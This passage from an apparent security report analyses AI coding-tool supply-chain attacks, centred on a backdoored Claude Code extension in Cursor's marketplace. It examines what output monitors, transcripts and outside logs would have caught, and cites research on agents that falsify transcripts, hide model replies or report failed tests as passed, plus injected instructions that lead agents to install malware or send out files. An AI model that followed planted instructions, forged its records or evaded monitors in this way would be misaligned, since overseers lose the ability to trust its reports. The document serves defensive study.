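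Nobody has reported a successful login, and The Hacker News reported no further malware on victims' computers. Cursor and the company hosting the attacker's server took the server offline, which stopped the tunnel from working. The code also contained instructions for Linux, but Cursor identified altered files only for Windows and macOS.

Uninstalling the extension did not clean the computer, because the login key and background program were stored outside the extension's folder. The background program would keep trying to connect, and the computer would still accept the attacker's key. Cursor released scripts to remove both and advised users to consider rebuilding affected computers. It also told them to replace their credentials from a different, trusted computer. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports similar advice from Sophos.

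### How suspicion moved from Anthropic to Cursor

Early reports suggested that Anthropic was the likely point of entry. On 30 October, OpenSourceMalware wrote that an attacker had published the malicious version on Open VSX. It noted that an Anthropic employee owned the listing, but said it did not know whether the attacker had compromised that person or some other part of the publishing process. It also warned about the same version on Microsoft's marketplace as a precaution.

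Further down in the article, OpenSourceMalware was more careful, acknowledging that it had not established where its copy came from and that the copy did not prove a compromise of Anthropic's official release. Since Cursor's marketplace draws on Open VSX, researchers could easily have mistaken a file from one for a file from the other. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), published the same morning, compared the first claims with registry records.

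Cursor said in its notice that Anthropic had not developed the malicious version. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) cites a post, quoted by The Register, in which a member of Anthropic's technical staff said that the official channels were fine and only Cursor users were affected. According to Rojas, Microsoft said that its marketplace had never distributed the malicious copies and that the incident had not affected Claude Code's npm package. Microsoft added that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised.

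Hall reports that version 2.1.313 nevertheless disappeared from npm and Microsoft's marketplace. The removal was probably a precaution, given Microsoft's statement. Anthropic had released a clean version, 2.1.314, on Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace by 30 October.

Much of the public evidence that cleared Anthropic comes from the companies involved, and Microsoft's remark about Anthropic's systems is second-hand. Cursor's account is still convincing because Cursor accepted responsibility for a break-in to its own system when it could have used the early reports to blame someone else.

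### From a supplier's key to the extension cache

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions at Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and attributed the theft of billing information and secrets to a well-known criminal group seeking money. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and more customer data.

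Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage area where the companies shared data. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy the contents. Cursor gives no date for the copying, so it is unclear which of the two breaches exposed the key.

The storage area contained records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was allowed to use for training models. A few records still contained working credentials. The attacker used these credentials, and the data they gave access to, to reach the extension cache in three steps.

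| What the attacker had | What it opened |
|---|---|
| The key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Read-only storage containing agent session records |
| Credentials left in those records | Some of the online services that Cursor uses for its own work |
| A credential among the data taken from Cursor's internal systems | The cache that delivered extensions |

The first key could only read data, so it could not have changed an extension by itself, but the data included other credentials. In the second step, the attacker reached archived source code, some customer support messages, summaries of agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support staff. Cursor has not identified the credential that opened the cache.

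The second step also needs more explanation. Cursor says the records exposed customers' API credentials and that the attacker started with those to reach services Cursor uses, but not why a customer's credential would work there. Some of the sessions may have belonged to Cursor's own staff, who presumably use its editor too.

The timing of Cursor's response is also uncertain. Cursor says its monitoring detected the intruder, after which it disabled Fireworks' key and began replacing other credentials. Its account describes these steps before the malicious extension but doesn't date them. If the account is in chronological order, the attacker used a credential that Cursor had not yet replaced. Disabling Fireworks' key could not cancel the other credentials the attacker had already copied. Cursor last saw activity by the attacker on 1 November and says it blocked that attempt.

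The damage could have been much wider if the attacker had reached Cursor's own updates. Cursor keeps its editor's code in a separate system and says the attacker never entered that system or obtained the keys used to sign releases. It also checked the other extensions in the marketplace and found them authentic.

### Why session records need the protection given to passwords

An agent's session record includes the files the agent opened and the output of its commands, so in ordinary use it can contain a password that the user never typed. Cursor has not explained how the credentials got into its records.

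A key from a year-old conversation also works as well as a new one if its owner has not cancelled it. Companies may copy the conversation for training or analysis, and each copy gives an intruder another place to look.

Cursor says the attacker obtained session records for fewer than 0.05% of users and API credentials for less than 0.01% of customers. Most customers therefore avoided exposure, but these percentages are a poor measure of the risk to Cursor itself, since a few working credentials were enough to start the later intrusions.

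Other Fireworks customers lost different kinds of data. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reports that someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts did not go off.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes the exposure of AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces on Notion, an online service for documents and notes. For most of these workspaces, the transcripts had no label identifying the author or workspace and omitted the results of tool calls, which are one of the main ways secrets enter an agent's record. Removing names protects the writer's privacy, but a leaked key can work even if the thief doesn't know whose it is. Notion told affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat.

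Customers also need prompt notice to replace an exposed key in time. Fireworks first told Notion on 2 November that intruders had obtained a small set of data, which Notion found contained only artificial test data. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November, more than a month after Fireworks discovered its first breach, although the transcripts may have come from the second.

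Session records can't be protected in exactly the same way as passwords, because people and models need to read them, whereas websites normally store passwords in a form that can't be reversed. Comparable care would mean removing secrets before storage, letting few people and programs read the records, and deleting them once they are no longer needed. If a record leaks, its owner should treat every credential in it as stolen.

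Cursor has taken some of these steps. It ended Fireworks' access to shared data, replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems and expanded its scanning for stored secrets. Where it could, it also limited credentials to certain networks, so a stolen copy may not work elsewhere. A secret in stored records can still be read until the scanner finds it. The breach did not expose prompts or code from people using Cursor's Privacy Mode, whose sessions were not in the shared storage.

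Cursor also rebuilt the marketplace. Its list of completed measures does not include a new check that cached files match those on Open VSX.

### Packages that rewrote Cursor after installation

In an earlier attack, Cursor users received a genuine program, which malware then changed on their computers. *Cursor npm Credential Stealer (May 2025)*, a summary of research by the security company Socket, describes three npm packages aimed at Cursor users on Macs and reports just over 3,200 combined downloads, 2,771 of them of sw-cur.

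The sw-cur package was advertised as the cheapest access to Cursor's service on the internet, which could appeal to developers who paid separately for each request to an expensive model. Once a user ran one of the packages, it stole the user's Cursor login, downloaded encrypted code and used it to overwrite one of Cursor's program files. The altered editor could then upload files and run commands sent by the attacker, and no step of the attack depended on a model's response.

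The new code took effect only when Cursor restarted. The sw-cur package closed the editor itself and turned off Cursor's automatic updates, which could have replaced the altered file with a clean one. The other two packages prompted the user to restart the editor. All three were still on npm when Socket published its findings on 7 May 2025.

The two attacks left evidence in different places. In October 2026, Cursor delivered the altered extension itself, so it could remove the file from its cache and contact the users who might have received it. In May 2025, the evidence was in the npm packages and in the changed program file on each user's computer, while Cursor's delivery records would have shown only normal downloads. Checking Cursor at download would have found nothing wrong, because the change came later.

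In both cases, the malware remained after users removed its original source. The 2025 code was inside Cursor, so removing the npm package left it in place, and users had to reinstall the editor from a clean copy. The 2026 backdoor was outside the Claude Code extension, so users who reinstalled the extension still had to find and remove the login key and background program.

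## What a monitor of model outputs would have seen in each case

The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace did not depend on Claude to work, so even a flawless monitor of Claude's replies would have found nothing wrong. Some of the earlier attacks did depend on a model, and a monitor might have caught those.

The table covers attacks and leaves out flaws that only researchers exploited. A "sign" is anything in a record that a careful reader could recognise as harmful or out of place. "Observed" means someone has published such a sign from that kind of record, either from the attack itself or from running the attacker's software in a test. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the software worked, and "unknown" means the public accounts don't give enough information to tell. The entries for the action log assume that an organisation had turned the log on and set it to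 record full details. Build and distribution records here include the published files.

| Case | What attackers altered or added | The model's part | Provider's log | Transcript | Action log | Endpoint | Build and distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor npm packages, May 2025 | Cursor's program file, after installation | None | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) |
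| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Official extension | Intended, but the call failed | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | Unknown | Sign (observed) |
| Nx, August 2025 | Official npm packages | Asked to search for files | Sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) | Sign (observed) |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Connector | Wrote accurate tool calls | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) |
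| ClawHavoc skills, early 2026 | Skills | Unclear, since a person could follow the instructions instead | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) |
| Cline's issue helper, early 2026 | Build cache | Probably followed planted instructions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sign (observed) |
| Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 | Official npm package | None | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) | Sign (observed) |
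| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Official PyPI package | None | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) | Sign (observed) |
| codexui-android, spring 2026 | Web interface for Codex | None in the theft | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) |
| Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, spring 2026 | Packages and project settings | None | No sign (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) |
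| Nx Console, May 2026 | Official extension | None | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) |
| Paperclip copies, July 2026 | Skills and a copied program | Asked to run a program | Sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Official package and Docker images | None | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) |
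| Instruction file in Downloads, October 2026 | Agent configuration file | Tried to install a malicious package | Sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) | Unknown |
| Claude Code in Cursor, October 2026 | Extension in the delivery cache | None | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | No sign (inferred) | Sign (inferred) | Sign (observed) |

Build and distribution records contained an observed sign in 14 of the 15 cases, partly because outsiders could examine them. Anyone can download a package or read a public repository, but providers' logs and users' transcripts are private, so every sign listed in those columns is inferred.

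In six of the cases, an attacker used, tried to use, or may have used a model to do harm. In the postmark-mcp case, the model's output was accurate, and another program copied data afterwards. In the other eight, ordinary malicious code did the damage without using a model.

### Harmful requests that reach a model

A model's output could alert a monitor to a harmful request whether the model complies, for example by writing a command or a list of files, or refuses. Claude refused some of the Nx malware's requests, so even without access to any victim's computer, a provider might have found nearly the same request coming from many unrelated customers within a few hours by searching its own log for refusals.

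The instruction file in the Downloads folder should have been easier to catch. A monitor with a list of known malicious packages could have recognised the package name in the tool call. In the Paperclip case, an agent that followed the setup guide had to request a program from the attacker's server and run it. If the call from the altered Amazon Q extension had worked and the model had complied, the model would have written commands to delete the user's home folder and cloud servers. Most monitors would have recognised those commands as abnormal.

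Other harmful output looks ordinary, such as the file-search command that Gemini wrote in a test of the Nx request, or the package installation that Claude wrote in Khan's test of Cline's issue helper. A monitor that checks one command at a time will struggle to detect these. It also needs to compare the command with what the user asked for. No victim of the Nx malware, for example, had asked for a list of cryptocurrency wallets.

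Output monitoring is also useful when there is no attacker. Vyskočil and colleagues describe a study in which Kozak, Moghaddam and Sivaraman examined more than 12,000 actions by coding agents, using five models on 93 software setup tasks. The study's detector found insecure actions in four main categories. The agents were unaltered, but their models made unsafe choices. A checksum or provenance record can't reveal such a mistake, and endpoint monitoring would usually record it as normal user activity.

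Claude Code and Codex include model-based reviewers that check actions before they run. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested each tool with five kinds of reviewer failure, including an empty reply and a dropped connection. The tools blocked the action every time, though only after one to three minutes of retries. With a working OpenAI model as the reviewer in both tools, Codex approved all 30 harmless actions and Claude Code approved 14 of 15.

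These results suggest that the reviewers fail safely and rarely obstruct honest work. Li and colleagues did not test how many harmful actions the reviewers stop. The agent controls some of the text each reviewer reads. Vyskočil and colleagues think a second AI watching the first can be effective, but they warn that someone who can trick one agent may be able to trick both.

### Accurate output that another program changes or copies

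Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp adds a hidden recipient to emails. If one person's agent emails an invoice using this version and another person's agent emails the same invoice using a clean version, both models write the same tool call and receive the same report of success. A monitor that reads only what the models write gets the same text in both cases. However capable it is, it must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them.

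Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general form of this argument for logs. If a set of records fits both a history in which a claim about an agent is true and one in which it is false, no sound rule that uses only those records can decide the claim. The only correct verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor needs another record.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends emails with attachments. The agent's signed log lists three external emails, but the firm's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, lists four. The log's valid signature does not explain the missing entry.

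In the postmark-mcp case, the agent's tool calls and the mail service's log would have shown the same number of emails. The recipients were different, so an investigator had to compare the addresses in the two records. Not every audit log has enough detail for that. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard on agent identity requires logs to include the action an agent requested, but doesn't require details such as the recipient.

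Whether a monitor could detect a malicious gateway would depend on where the monitor ran. If the gateway rewrote a harmless tool call on its way to the user's computer, the provider's log would contain the original, and a monitor there would find nothing. A monitor inside the coding agent would see the rewritten call and might block it, but would wrongly attribute it to the model. Comparing the provider's log with the agent's transcript would reveal the change. So far, only researchers are known to have altered traffic in this way.

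These cases fit Chu's argument that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Filtering inputs and outputs can cover a model that takes one input and returns one output, but an agent also has memory, tools and connectors. But many real attacks cross layers. For example, the file in the Downloads folder arrived outside the model, but its effect would have appeared in the model's tool calls.

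### Malicious code that runs without a model

When an install script steals a password, a monitor has no harmful model output to read. A victim who was using a model at the time would receive the same replies as on a clean computer. If a thief later used a stolen model key, the provider's log would contain those requests, but the theft would already have happened and the requests could be harmless.

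Endpoint monitoring is better suited to these attacks because it records what programs do, regardless of who started them. For example, runaway processes exposed the March LiteLLM malware. In October, Cursor advised customers to search their endpoint, network and extension-installation records for traces of the altered extension, but did not suggest searching their conversations with Claude.

The unwanted program may be an AI agent, as OpenClaw was in the Cline attack. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an open-source detector for agents that an organisation has not approved. It reads what Windows already records, including running processes, network connections, recent address lookups and files. Each clue is weak by itself, so the detector combines them and gives the evidence for every finding. OpenClaw was installed but not running after the Cline update, so its files would probably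 have been the most useful clue.

Several kinds of endpoint record may be necessary. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) collected five kinds during each test run, covering file changes and the requests that programs make to the operating system. No single kind supplied everything the paper's detectors needed, but four of them together contained evidence of all 16 tested combinations of operation and target.

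Endpoint records rarely show why a program opened a file or where the program came from. Build and distribution records can help establish its origin, because an investigator can use them to check whether the program on the computer is the one its maker meant to release.

### A compromised tool writes its own transcript

The program that runs an agent's commands also writes the transcript, so an attacker who has altered that program controls both. The public accounts of these attacks do not describe a falsified transcript. Still, an investigator who suspects the program can't clear it by reading the transcript, because a false transcript could look exactly like a true one.

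Transcripts have little protection even when the tool is genuine. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own transcripts when approval requests were off. The researchers also added an invented entry to saved sessions in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. When they resumed the sessions, each tool passed the entry to the model as a user message in eight out of eight runs.

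A signature or similar safeguard can reveal only changes made after a record is written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later edits could be detected. They then made aider omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

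This limits the value of advice such as that in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which tells organisations that deploy agents to make their logs tamper-evident. The advice is sound for protecting an accurate log from later changes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) says that audits relying on an agent's own logs produce "a narrative, not evidence".

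Careful reading does not solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, then showed the originals and altered copies separately to three models and a panel of people.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Original records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

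Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records. The researchers had designed the changes to be hard to spot, so cruder ones might be easier to find. Newer models may also do better, but even a very capable reader has nothing to compare the record with.

Records can also mislead by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, rejects a reply if the model asks for several actions at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records looked complete but were missing rejected replies. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three had only a log that the framework itself wrote.

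### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's check

Ken Thompson described a more extreme version of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It involved the compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into a program a computer can run. Programmers who inspect source code usually assume that the compiler translates it faithfully.

Thompson changed a compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program and insert a secret password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes again. After compiling this version once, he could delete the changes from the source. The compiled version would still turn the clean source into a compromised compiler, which would produce a compromised login program "with no trace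 in source anywhere".

He concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use untrusted code. His example was a compiler, but he said any program that handles other programs would have worked.

A coding agent is in a similar position between its user and the computer. The attackers here needed nothing as elaborate as Thompson's self-copying change. His reasoning still applies to even the simplest altered tool, because studying evidence more closely will not clear a suspected program if the program produced that evidence.

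David Wheeler set out a partial reply in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), developing an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Wheeler's method brings in a second compiler with a separate history. Call the suspect compiler A and the independent one T. The investigator needs the source code of A and of its "parent", the compiler that supposedly produced A. In many cases, the two sources are the same. The check has three steps:

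1. Use T to compile the parent's source, which gives a new compiler, B.
2. Use B to compile A's source, which gives another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will usually be a different file from the original parent compiler, because T translates code in its own way. But B and the parent come from the same source, so they should behave alike and produce the same file from A's source. If C and A are identical, A matches its source code. A hidden change like Thompson's would make C and A differ, unless T or the tools used for the check contained a matching change.

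Recompiling A's source with A itself would not be enough, because a corrupted compiler can reproduce itself perfectly. Using the independent compiler prevents this. Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and applied it to four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

The proof requires that T understand the source code's language and that the compilers always give the same output for the same input. The investigator must also have good reason to trust T and the tools used for the comparison, at least for this task. Wheeler's method therefore still requires trust, but it forces an attacker to corrupt two independent compilers in compatible ways, which is much harder than corrupting one.

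Even if a program matches its public source, the source may be malicious. In the Amazon Q attack, the malicious change was in AWS's own repository, so a faithful rebuild would have included it. Comparing the two is more informative when an attacker changes the package but not the public source, as with codexui-android and the October release of LiteLLM.

### Tests of a log kept outside the agent

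Wheeler's method can't check a model's replies directly, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. Dai and colleagues instead compared two records of the same run, one written by the agent framework and one that the framework could not write to.

The outside log stored every request and reply between the framework and the model, and recorded every process that started and every file that changed on the computer. A program then compared this log with the framework's own record. An item that appeared only in the outside log suggested that the framework had omitted something, and an item that appeared only in the framework's record suggested that the framework had invented or changed something.

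This comparison caught all 28 of aider's false records, which the hash chain had accepted. The researchers then tested it on altered and unaltered records from the same runs of five frameworks, including Cline.

| Test | Altered records detected | Clean records flagged as containing invented or changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek, five frameworks | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three frameworks | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
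| Later runs of Cline and opencode | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The figure of one false alarm in 115 is too favourable. The researchers wrote some of the exceptions for harmless differences after seeing those records, and without those exceptions the program would have flagged 37. The test with GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence because they fixed all the rules beforehand. In that test, the program also reported missing items in 15 clean records, but these were real omissions by SWE-agent.

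An operator could falsify an outside log too, so the researchers also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the outside log exactly. The provider's log is therefore useful even in attacks where the model's replies contain no sign of harm, because it can confirm what passed between the tool and the model if the provider keeps it long enough.

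Another experiment shows why the log also has to cover processes on the computer. In 14 runs, the researchers made a framework report any failed software test as a success, both to the model and in the framework's own record. The log of model traffic contained the same false result, because the framework had sent it to the model. A separate log of processes showed the real result in all 11 runs where a test failed, and it raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

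The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and one research group ran them in a controlled environment. The researchers assumed that the framework could not alter the outside log or contact the model by another route, and they enforced both conditions in the GPT-5.5 runs. On an ordinary laptop, the agent has the user's permissions, so neither condition is guaranteed.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, tested a similar approach on a server running Claude Code. AgentSight uses the operating system to record the agent's processes, files and network connections, and reads the traffic between the agent and its model. It links each model reply to the actions that follow, and a second model judges whether those actions fit the task. Recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average across three kinds of task, with three runs of each.

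In one trial, a project's readme file led an agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. A record of tool calls alone might have contained only a successful command, and a record of processes alone would not have included the reason it ran. The trial shows that the method can work, but it does not establish how reliable the method is, because it covered a single staged attack and did not measure false alarms.

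In the Nx attack, a log kept outside the agent would have preserved the malicious requests to the AI tools, but it would not have shown who wrote them. Li and colleagues call for an outside log that also links every action to the input that caused it, which would partly fill that gap. In the postmark-mcp case, an outside log would only have matched the agent's own record, and an investigator would still have needed the mail service's log.

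More logging also means more stored secrets, like those the Cursor intruder found in saved agent sessions. Zhao recommends keeping only the details an auditor needs in the independent record, and limiting who can read it and for how long. For a connector that sends email, that could mean keeping the recipients and a fingerprint of each attachment, but not the text of the messages.

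## Which defences would have stopped which cases

Records help people find an attack after it happens. Other measures could have kept the altered software off many computers or left it with little to steal, but none covers every case. A defence against stolen publish tokens does little against an intruder inside the build pipeline, and checking a publisher's identity does not help when the publisher is the attacker.

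### A 24-hour wait, release by release

Many of the altered releases were available for only hours, so the simplest defence is to wait before installing anything new. Waiting gives others time to find and withdraw a bad release. The table compares a 24-hour wait with the two-hour delay that VS Code introduced in June 2026.

| Altered release | How long users could get it | Two-hour wait | 24-hour wait |
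|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console, May 2026 | 18 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace, 36 on Open VSX | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 hours 12 minutes for the main package, nearly 12 hours for two others | Lets it in | Keeps it out |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 8 hours | Lets it in | Keeps it out if the package manager skips deprecated versions |
| Claude Code in Cursor, October 2026 | 11 hours 8 minutes | Lets it in | Depends on when the clock starts |
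| Amazon Q, July 2025 | 31 hours 29 minutes | Lets it in | Lets it in |

The condition on Cline matters because Cline deprecated version 2.3.0 on npm but did not delete it. The altered version became a day old at 11:26 UTC on 18 February, and its clean replacement at 19:23. During those eight hours, a package manager that checked only age would have selected the altered version.

Amazon Q has the same problem. With a 24-hour wait, version 1.84.0 would have become available at 20:29 on 18 July, seven and a half hours before AWS released the replacement. An editor that updated then would have waited another day for the clean version, so it would have kept the bad one for about 31 and a half hours, the same as without the wait. A longer wait would have helped only if AWS had withdrawn 1.84.0 before the wait ended, and the hour of the withdrawal is unknown.

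In Cursor's marketplace, the attacker replaced files under version numbers that Anthropic had already used. A waiting period counted from Anthropic's release might have ended before then, so it would have had to restart when the files changed.

A 24-hour wait would also have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, which each lasted less than three hours. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose public malware record appeared nine days after the harmful version, or the Paperclip copies and codexui-android, which lasted for weeks.

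Even if everyone delays installing new releases, somebody still has to find the bad ones. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the bad Cline release after 14 minutes, and a maintainer recognised the false Nx Console release from an email, so neither discovery needed a victim. But users reported the first Nx attack, and a crash on a user's computer exposed the bad LiteLLM release. Those two might have taken longer to find if everyone had waited a day. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes programmers who disagree about whether delays are sensible. One called them the "lowest tech solution" to the problem, while another replied that they give scanners time to work and need no updated detection rules.

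### What the wait costs

Waiting before installing new releases also delays security fixes. If a tool's maker releases 12 security fixes a year, a 24-hour wait leaves each computer with a publicly known flaw for 12 extra days a year, and a three-day wait for 36. Across 1,000 computers, that is 12,000 or 36,000 computer-days a year.

Most of those days will pass without an attack, so the total has to be weighed against the infections avoided. Suppose, for illustration, that each computer has a 1% chance per year of receiving a malicious release that a 24-hour wait would block, and that either kind of break-in does equal harm. The wait is then worthwhile if each extra day without a fix carries less than a 1 in 1,200 chance of a break-in (1% divided by 12 extra days a year).

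For a coding agent on a laptop, the daily risk is probably below that level. More than a year after Anthropic fixed the best known of Claude Code's trust flaws, a public tracker still listed it as not known to be exploited. The risk is higher for a gateway exposed to the internet, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw and then look for unpatched servers. Administrators need a way to install urgent fixes immediately, but they should judge the urgency themselves, since an attacker can also describe a malicious release as urgent.

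The option to set a minimum package age is now widely available. In October 2025, Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* reported that pnpm and Yarn offered this option but npm did not. Evil Martians, a software consultancy, now gives settings for npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun, and recommends a minimum of three days. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, also waits three days before suggesting a new version.

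Agents make a waiting period before installing new releases more useful because they install so many packages. Bloom Security, using data from dozens of organisations, estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. That is about 12 a day, so even a malicious release that is available for only a few hours has a fair chance of coinciding with an installation.

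### Blocking install scripts

Version 12 of npm no longer runs install scripts by default. GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* calls disabling these scripts the most effective defence against supply-chain attacks and says it completely blocks attacks that rely on them.

Blocking install scripts would have stopped the first Nx attack, the altered Cline release and the SAP packages that began Mini Shai-Hulud, because the harmful code in each started from an install script. It would have had no effect on the March LiteLLM releases, codexui-android or the altered editor extensions, where the harmful code was in the program itself.

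Some legitimate packages, including Anthropic's npm package for Claude Code, need their install scripts, so a user who blocks scripts may have to make exceptions. InfoQ expects npm's new default to break builds whose owners never checked what ran during installation.

### Bitwarden's command-line tool, April 2026

An attack on the password manager Bitwarden used both routes. Bitwarden's command-line tool isn't an AI product, but developers use such tools to keep credentials out of ordinary files, which Nx now requires its staff to do.

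On 22 April 2026, according to Sophos, an attacker compromised a GitHub Action (a reusable component of a build pipeline) that Bitwarden used. The attacker then published an altered version of Bitwarden's package, 2026.4.0, to npm. Bitwarden says npm distributed it from 5:57 to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time. Sophos puts the package's normal downloads at more than 70,000 a week, which at an even rate would be roughly 650 in that time, though the number of victims may differ.

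SafeDep's *Bitwarden CLI Supply Chain Compromise* explains that the attacker replaced the tool's entry point with code that downloaded and ran a credential stealer. Phoenix Security's *Bitwarden CLI Backdoored* says that either an install script or ordinary use of the tool could trigger the malware. Someone who had blocked install scripts could therefore still have run the malware by starting the tool.

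A 24-hour wait would have kept the release out. The same condition applies as for Cline, because Bitwarden says it deprecated the version. Pinning would have protected anyone who stayed on an earlier release. Bitwarden could also have pinned the build component, which would have kept out a later malicious version of it.

Bitwarden found no evidence that the attacker had reached its production systems or users' vaults, but the malware searched for credentials elsewhere on the computers it infected. SafeDep advises anyone who installed version 2026.4.0 to treat the computer and its exposed credentials as compromised.

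### Trusted publishing after the attacker reaches the pipeline

Trusted publishing would have blocked the direct uploads that spread the altered Nx and Cline packages if npm had also refused stored tokens. The same measures on PyPI would have blocked LiteLLM's March releases. Each project adopted or began enforcing trusted publishing only after the attack.

Trusted publishing might not have kept the Nx, LiteLLM and Cline attackers out for long. Two days before the malicious Nx release, the attacker ran Nx's release pipeline on a branch containing an altered script. If Nx had set up trusted publishing to accept any branch, the attacker might have released the malware that way. LiteLLM's compromised scanner ran in the same environment as its publishing step, and whoever stole Cline's token had probably controlled a job that published test versions. Nx later began requiring a person to approve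 each release, a check that trusted publishing alone does not provide.

Attackers exploited this gap at Red Hat in June 2026. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) describes how they used a maintainer's account to put a counterfeit release job on short-lived branches. The job published more than 30 packages carrying the Miasma worm. npm accepted them because it checked the release job's filename but not its branch. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but this did not stop the attack because the attackers never touched that branch.

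Bloom Security found a different fault in how npm identified a trusted repository (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). npm relied on the repository's name, although GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number. When a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, someone else could sometimes claim the old name and gain the right to publish the package. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month, and showed that the method worked on its own package. It does not know whether anyone used the flaw in an attack.

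Bloom reported the problem on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. On 2 October, GitHub announced that a new trusted-publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and that the first release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz points out that GitHub has not said whether it tied older arrangements the same way. This may matter little, because The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only repositories that had never published a version of the package.

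npm also offers staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. An intruder in the pipeline would then need the maintainer's cooperation or a way to imitate it. The rule works best when a release is unexpected, as with Nx Console, whose maintainer knew that none was due. AWS intended to release Amazon Q 1.84.0, so an approver would have had to read the changes to find a reason to refuse. Staged publishing is optional, and InfoQ notes that projects have adopted it unevenly.

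### What provenance proves

Provenance can confirm a package's source and build pipeline, but not that the source is harmless, that the pipeline was free of intruders, or that anyone at the company intended the release. It protects users only if someone checks that the recorded source and pipeline are the expected ones.

| Release | Provenance | What a check would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025, and Cline, February 2026 | None | A rule that rejects packages without it |
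| Red Hat, June 2026 | Valid, naming a short-lived branch | A rule about which branch may release |
| Bloom's test of the npm flaw | Valid, naming the repository that had taken over the old name | The repository's permanent number, since the name could match |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Valid, naming the correct repository, branch and release job | Evidence from outside the provenance |

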